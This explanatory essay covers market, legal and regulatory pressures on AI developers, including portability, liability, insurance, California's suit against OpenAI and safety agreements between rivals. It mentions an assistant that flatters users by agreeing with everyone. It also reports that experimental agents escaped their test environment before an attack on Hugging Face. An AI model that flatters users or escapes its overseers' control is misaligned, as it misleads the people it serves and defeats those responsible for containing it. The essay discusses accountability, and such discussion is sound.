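The company must also survey customers who have left, not only those who stayed. When half of the users learned the truth in time, the assistant that agreed with everyone kept 55 of every 100 users. Those 55 had either never discovered its mistake or happened to have a good plan, so a survey of them alone would find no complaints. Fewer people answer late surveys, and a developer that waits for them also trains its next model more slowly than a rival that uses today's thumbs-up ratings.

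### Taking a chat history elsewhere

Data portability, the right to take one's data to another provider, makes it easier for customers to leave a company. European data protection law has included this right since 2018. It covers data that people have provided, which should include their messages to a chatbot, but regulators have read it as excluding what a company infers about them. An assistant's memory contains both kinds of data. ChatGPT's export feature and Claude's import feature provide some portability without any legal duty to do so.

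Portability can lower prices. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone companies, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI then lowered their prices. That was good for customers, but lower prices also shrink the margin that gives a firm a reason to be careful. In the example of the firm that charges $20 and spends $12 on careful service, suppose portability doubled the share of customers who left after a scandal, but competition cut the price to $16. The firm's margin on each customer would fall from $8 to $4, and the two effects would cancel out.

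Transferring memory also raises a privacy problem, because notes about a user contain details about her family and colleagues, who haven't agreed to the transfer. A rival that receives the notes also learns what she likes to hear. Portability is worth having for other reasons, but it doesn't help people who don't know about a company's misconduct or don't mind it.

### Making companies pay for harm to strangers

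Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, lets people penalize a company without being its customers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says the only way to reduce AI's harms is through liability, regulation, and an end to the race among developers. Courts can already hear liability claims, but it is often unclear what a developer owes to whom, because Congress is at an impasse and state laws cover only particular uses. Lawsuits have probably already influenced companies, including Character.AI.

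Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. In the earlier example, a firm with a million customers could save $4 million a year by being careless. If carelessness adds a one-in-four chance each year of an accident that costs strangers $20 million, the expected compensation is $5 million a year, so the firm takes care. But liability changes nothing in the earlier case of a one-in-a-thousand accident that destroys the firm and costs strangers $10 billion, because the firm would have no money left to pay them.

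Compulsory insurance could fill that gap in principle. An insurer covering the $10 billion would charge the careless firm at least $10 million a year, so the firm would rather spend $4 million on the precaution. In practice, insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, and many are excluding AI from their policies altogether. They have made more progress with ordinary business risks. Desai reports that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, to combine a standard security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents.

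The remaining option for the largest risks is laws that require precautions before anything goes wrong. But legislators need to know which precautions work, and they also face elections. Maskin and Tirole find that officials who cannot be removed do better than elected ones when the majority would probably seriously harm a minority. This is a reason to let courts protect people whom a popular product harms.

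### California against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI is the clearest current attempt to discipline an AI developer from outside the market. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

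The state relies on two laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. Klein and Leffler assumed that no court would enforce a firm's promises about quality, so a win for California would partly remove the need for customers to enforce them. The other law concerns public nuisance, interference with rights that a whole community shares, and it covers people who have never used ChatGPT.

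California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, and to order the repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any resulting profits. It also wants $2,500 per violation of the business-practices law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, about what OpenAI took in every five minutes in the third quarter. If it counted ten million misled users, each defendant would owe $25 billion. The changes in practice could matter more than the fines or much less, depending on how the court counts violations.

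In late November Bonta was still making his case in public, saying that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December. OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. It had acknowledged the failures in a report on August 26, before the investigation began, so the lawsuit probably didn't prompt those changes, though the threat of one may have.

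The suit has already brought out information that customers didn't have, including the figure of more than 80 incidents. A boycott can't compel a company to hand over documents. But the case began four months after the attack, and judges may struggle to decide what a safe test environment requires. Public opinion can still affect the process, because California elects both its attorney general and the judges of its superior courts. Duball also describes a private class action over the same attack, brought by a law firm and a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

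### Agreements between rivals

Even a company that wants to be careful may not dare to slow down alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that developers test one another's models, share incident reports, pool computing power for safety work and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

AI companies already cooperate in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, announced an information-sharing agreement, though few details are public. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. There is little evidence that any of these has delayed a release.

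Competition law is an obstacle because a joint pause could look like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Until 2024, American regulators had joint guidelines on when competitors could work together. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may discourage companies from cooperating, even if they would win. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to say which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

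Regulators have good reason to be wary of agreements between competitors. In the earlier example of two developers, both earned more when neither adopted the safeguard, so they would prefer an agreement to leave it out. In 1969, the US government accused car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. Regulators could permit agreements that set a minimum level of safety while banning any that set a maximum or fix prices. They would have to check what a pause was for, since companies could also use one to keep prices high.

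The White House Accord avoids part of this problem because the government brought the companies together and published their commitments. All six face the same deadlines, so none has to hire an auditor while its rivals wait. Chinese developers didn't sign, and any signatory can withdraw without a legal penalty.
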